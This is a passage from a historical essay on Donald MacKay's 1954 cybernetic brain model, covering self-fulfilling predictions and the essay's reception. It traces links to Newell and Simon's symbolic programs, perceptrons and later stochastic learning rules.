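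The claim is true of some people. A contrarian choosing between porridge and prunes will eat prunes if you announce that he will eat porridge, and vice versa. Neither announcement can come true, however much you know about him.

It is not true of everyone. Suppose that a woman's probability of going to a party is 0.8 minus half of whatever probability you announce. If you announce 0.8, her probability falls to 0.4. If you announce 0.4 instead, it is 0.6. But you can allow for the effect by looking for an announcement *a* that leaves her probability equal to *a*:

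a = 0.8 − 0.5a, so a = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.533

If you announce 0.533, her probability of going is 0.533. Even simple trial and error approaches this number, since repeatedly correcting the announcement gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, 0.525 and so on.

In 1954, the year of MacKay's essay, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a general result of this kind for economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon published one for election forecasts. If people's response changes smoothly with the announced figure and stays within the range a forecaster could announce, at least one announcement will come true, so MacKay's "never" was too strong. The result doesn't apply to the contrarian, because he switches from one act to the other with nothing in between.

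By 1960 MacKay had narrowed the claim. He granted that a scientist could allow for how reading a description would change the reader's breathing. He thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading produces. This argument is also inconclusive. The scientist only has to describe the state after reading, and a description can include itself, as a computer program can print its own complete text. Whether any description would be accurate once read depends on how the particular brain reacts.

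MacKay's 1985 wording is easier to defend because he denies only that a complete description of my future can have an "unconditional claim to our assent". Suppose the woman's probability of going is 0.8 if nobody announces anything. The figure of 0.533 is then correct only because you announced it, so she isn't ignoring a fact that was settled regardless of what she thought.

None of this applies to a prediction that the scientist keeps secret. Someone could write "prunes" on a card, seal it in an envelope and be right every morning. After the 1960 talk, C. W. Hume described a similar case, in which a scientist privately predicts prunes but tells the contrarian "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist can't claim that what he tells the contrarian ought to be believed. He accepted that secret predictions could be valid for observers, but he wouldn't call them true, because he took the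 truth to be what anyone would be right to believe.

As Norman describes, the philosopher C. J. F. Williams found the weakness in this argument the same year. "He is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday" may be true of a man who can't consistently believe it about himself, and a secret prediction could be true in the same way. Williams seems to be right, so MacKay's argument doesn't show that the future is open, though it does explain why someone who is deciding can't just wait to find out what the scientist has written.

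The argument also doesn't distinguish persons from machines, since a simple circuit could take a prediction as input and do the opposite. When Hume asked whether a computer program could reproduce the situation, MacKay agreed that it could reproduce the logic. He added that computers handle only the symbols of beliefs, and that persons are the ones who believe.

In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay (1985) imagined a secret agent called Bloggs, who hates classical music but plays the part of Joe, who loves it. Bloggs can improvise in conversation as Joe and fool everyone, but Joe isn't an additional person. MacKay thought that a program that produces a personality by following rules gives us no better reason to believe in an additional person. A machine would be different, he argued, if it also settled what to do next by physical experiment, as a slide rule finds a product by setting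 two lengths end to end. He believed that the brain works partly in this way, and that if it does, nobody can ever write a complete specification of human behaviour.

No finite test could detect this difference, because a large enough table of rules would match the slide rule to any stated accuracy. Evidence that a machine is conscious would have to come at least partly from how it works inside. MacKay dismissed claims that the robots of his day were conscious, but he saw "no technical reason to deny (or to assert)" that an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person.

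## How did British and American cybernetics receive the essay?

Cyberneticists in both countries knew MacKay well, but there is little direct evidence of what they thought of this essay. They invited him to their meetings and printed his work mostly because of his other papers. Mays and Pirenne criticised him in print, but they were answering earlier papers. There may be no published reply to this one.

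### Who read it

Colin Cherry, a telecommunications engineer at Imperial College, reported on the Liverpool symposium in *Nature* that autumn, so British scientists could learn of it months before MacKay's talk appeared in print.

The American printings were for general scientific readers. *American Scientist* was the journal of Sigma Xi, an honour society for researchers in every field. The Smithsonian Institution printed the essay among eighteen articles on subjects including the Piltdown hoax, the spread of the cattle egret and the names of the American states. It also offered separate copies of each article on request while stocks lasted. The essay probably reached many more people through these printings than it would have in a conference volume, but few of them had any professional reason to answer it. Corner's article in the Smithsonian volume reports anatomists' doubts, but it isn't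 a reply to MacKay.

*The Simulation of Cognitive Processes* (Simmons and Simmons, 1961), a 22-page annotated bibliography in the *IRE Transactions on Electronic Computers*, lists the essay. The listing suggests that the essay still seemed relevant to people who wanted to simulate thinking, but it does not show that any of them used it. A. M. Andrew cited MacKay at a 1958 conference in Teddington, near London, but this is weaker evidence because the citation may refer to a different work.

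### The Ratio Club

MacKay's fellow members of the Ratio Club would have found much of the essay familiar. The two books in its short reference list, Ashby's *Design for a Brain* and Grey Walter's *The Living Brain*, are both by club members. The other entries are MacKay's own papers and the symposium he shared with Wisdom and Spilsbury.

The essay's purpose suited the club. Husbands and Holland say the club focused mainly on the brain sciences, whereas the corresponding American group leaned more towards mathematics. Many of the club's members wanted to build brain-like devices, some to test theories of the brain and some to make machines intelligent. MacKay's essay is about testing theories. Several of the psychiatrists he hoped to help were also members, including Ashby, Eliot Slater and Turner McLardy.

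The members did not share a single model, however. Ashby's elements were deterministic, unlike MacKay's. Albert Uttley, a former radar researcher, may have done the work closest to MacKay's. He designed machines that estimate conditional probabilities. For example, if food has followed fifteen of a bell's twenty rings, such a machine estimates the probability of food after the bell as 0.75. Uttley's surviving memoranda on this approach begin in 1954, the year MacKay's essay was published, but the two men had been meeting for years, so we can't infer from the date who influenced whom.

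The club stopped meeting regularly in 1955 and held one reunion in 1958. British cybernetics therefore lost its main forum for informal argument soon after the essay appeared.

### MacKay among the Americans

MacKay's American reputation began before the essay. In March 1951 he spoke about information at the eighth Macy conference, one of the New York meetings where McCulloch, Wiener and others developed cybernetics. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, measured how much a message narrows down the possibilities and deliberately ignored what it means. MacKay wanted to include meaning, which he defined by how a message changes the receiver's readiness to act. "The train leaves at six," for example, changes a great deal for someone who was planning to catch it at seven, but nothing for someone staying at home.

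The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that Shannon's approach prevailed partly because it was easier to quantify. Engineers could calculate the capacity of a telephone line without knowing who used it, but to measure meaning as MacKay defined it, they would have had to measure changes inside the listener. The essay's brain model had a similar disadvantage because it was largely non-numerical.

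MacKay nonetheless published in America. His 1952 paper with McCulloch appeared in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, the main journal of nerve-net theory. In 1956 he contributed a chapter, "The Epistemological Problem for Automata", to *Automata Studies*, which was edited by Shannon and the young mathematician John McCarthy and also included papers by Ashby and Uttley. In it MacKay asks how an artefact could form concepts of its own, and his answer develops the idea of the matching response from his Liverpool talk.

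John von Neumann's chapter in the same book also deals with unreliable elements, but he treats their unreliability as a defect to overcome. Suppose that a component gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If three such components work independently and the majority decides, the answer is wrong only when at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% if the vote-counter is reliable. Von Neumann had to allow for vote-counters failing too, and showed that with enough duplication the machine could still work dependably. MacKay wanted to keep some randomness as a source of new responses. The two aims are compatible, since a brain could need reliable signals in some places and guesses in others. But an engineer who had read only von Neumann would have had no reason to build MacKay's uncertain triggers.

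McCarthy also wanted MacKay at the 1956 Dartmouth College summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. That May he listed MacKay among six people who were to stay for the whole workshop, but MacKay did not attend and so missed Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presenting a quite different way of modelling thought.

### Newell and Simon's programs

Newell and Simon, working with the programmer Clifford Shaw, modelled thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Their Logic Theorist searched for proofs in formal logic and found them for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A later program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with its goal, chose a difference and looked for a step that would reduce it. In *Steps toward the synthetic method*, the historian Roberto Cordeschi discusses this work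 alongside MacKay's self-organising systems as two theories of human cognition. He prefers to study concrete examples rather than treat the two as representatives of opposing paradigms.

Cordeschi's advice is useful here, because the two programmes had more in common than their reputations suggest. Newell and Simon also wanted a model that went about a task as people do, and they looked for mismatches. They asked a student to think aloud while he transformed one logical expression into another, then compared his remarks with a record of the program's steps. Once, the student seemed to consider two forms of a rule together, while the program tried them one after the other. MacKay hoped for this sort of mismatch because it helps locate a particular part of the model that might be wrong.

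MacKay differed most from Newell and Simon over what a model had to explain. Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about the program, and they did not claim that the brain's parts resembled a computer's, so they could ignore nerve cells altogether. MacKay wanted one model that physiologists and psychologists could both test. He also wanted its rules to develop from experience. In the Logic Theorist, the programmers supplied the rules of inference and the methods of search, although the program could reuse theorems it had already proved.

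The symbolic approach gained support first because anyone with a suitable computer could run the program and see where it got stuck, while MacKay's essay offered a sketch of a network and an analogy with guns. The approach also went against his expectation that the digital-computer model would gradually be abandoned. The model did lose support as a claim that nerve cells are simple on-off relays, but it became more influential as a way of describing thought over the next two decades than it had been in 1954.

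### What became of self-organising models

Research on networks that learn continued after Dartmouth. MacKay spoke at the Teddington conference in November 1958, as did Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist who presented the perceptron, a network that learns to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Rosenblatt told the meeting that the only earlier machine capable of improving spontaneously, without an experimenter to teach it, was Ashby's homeostat. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer replied coldly. Rosenblatt's claim credited Ashby but no other member of the Ratio Club.

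In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not compute certain properties of a pattern, such as whether a figure is all in one piece, unless some of their elements examined very large parts of it. American interest in such networks, already weakening, fell further. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) quotes Peter Cariani's harsher account, that work on self-organising systems and neural networks had been "effectively liquidated". He attributed this to symbolic AI researchers gaining control of the funding in the mid-1960s, after cybernetics and artificial intelligence had coexisted for about a decade.

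Neural networks have since returned to the centre of AI, and some later ones closely resemble MacKay's. In 1992 the American computer scientist Ronald Williams published a learning rule for networks whose units fire at random with adjustable probabilities and receive only a general signal of success. The rule also deals with the credit-assignment problem, which MacKay left out.

A simplified version shows how. Suppose that a unit fires with a probability of 0.6. Whenever the network succeeds, the rule raises the unit's tendency to fire by 0.4 of a small step if it fired, and lowers it by 0.6 of a step if it didn't. If the unit has nothing to do with success, it will have fired in 60% of the successes, as it does at any other time, and the average change is

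0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

But if firing helps, the unit will have fired in more of the successes, say 80%, and the average change is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 of a step upwards. The changes to irrelevant units therefore cancel out over many trials, without anyone having to identify those units. This can still be very slow in a large network, because chance has a large effect on each trial.

MacKay would surely have recognised his guns in this, but the resemblance doesn't show that Williams got the idea from him. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) at least acknowledges MacKay for the matching response, though it cites his work of 1956, not the Liverpool essay, among the early algorithms for perception by negative feedback. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain continually predicts its input and uses the errors to correct the prediction,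 which is close to what MacKay proposed. The citation makes him a precursor, but it would take letters, notebooks or earlier citations to show that the people who developed the theory learned it from him.

This makes it hard to judge MacKay's forecast that his model, if it survived for twenty years, would have changed almost beyond recognition. By 1973 cybernetics had split up among neuroscience, control engineering and computer science. MacKay hadn't given up the ideas, but there was no recognised line of research built on the Liverpool model to compare with the original. His forecast didn't cover this case, in which the general idea lasts and other people independently arrive at something similar.

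The networks of the 1980s and 1990s would fit his description very well if they had descended from his model. Without evidence that they did, they support the more modest judgment that adjustable probabilities were worth studying. That was already a better guess than it looked in 1973, when the best-known models of human thought were digital computer programs.
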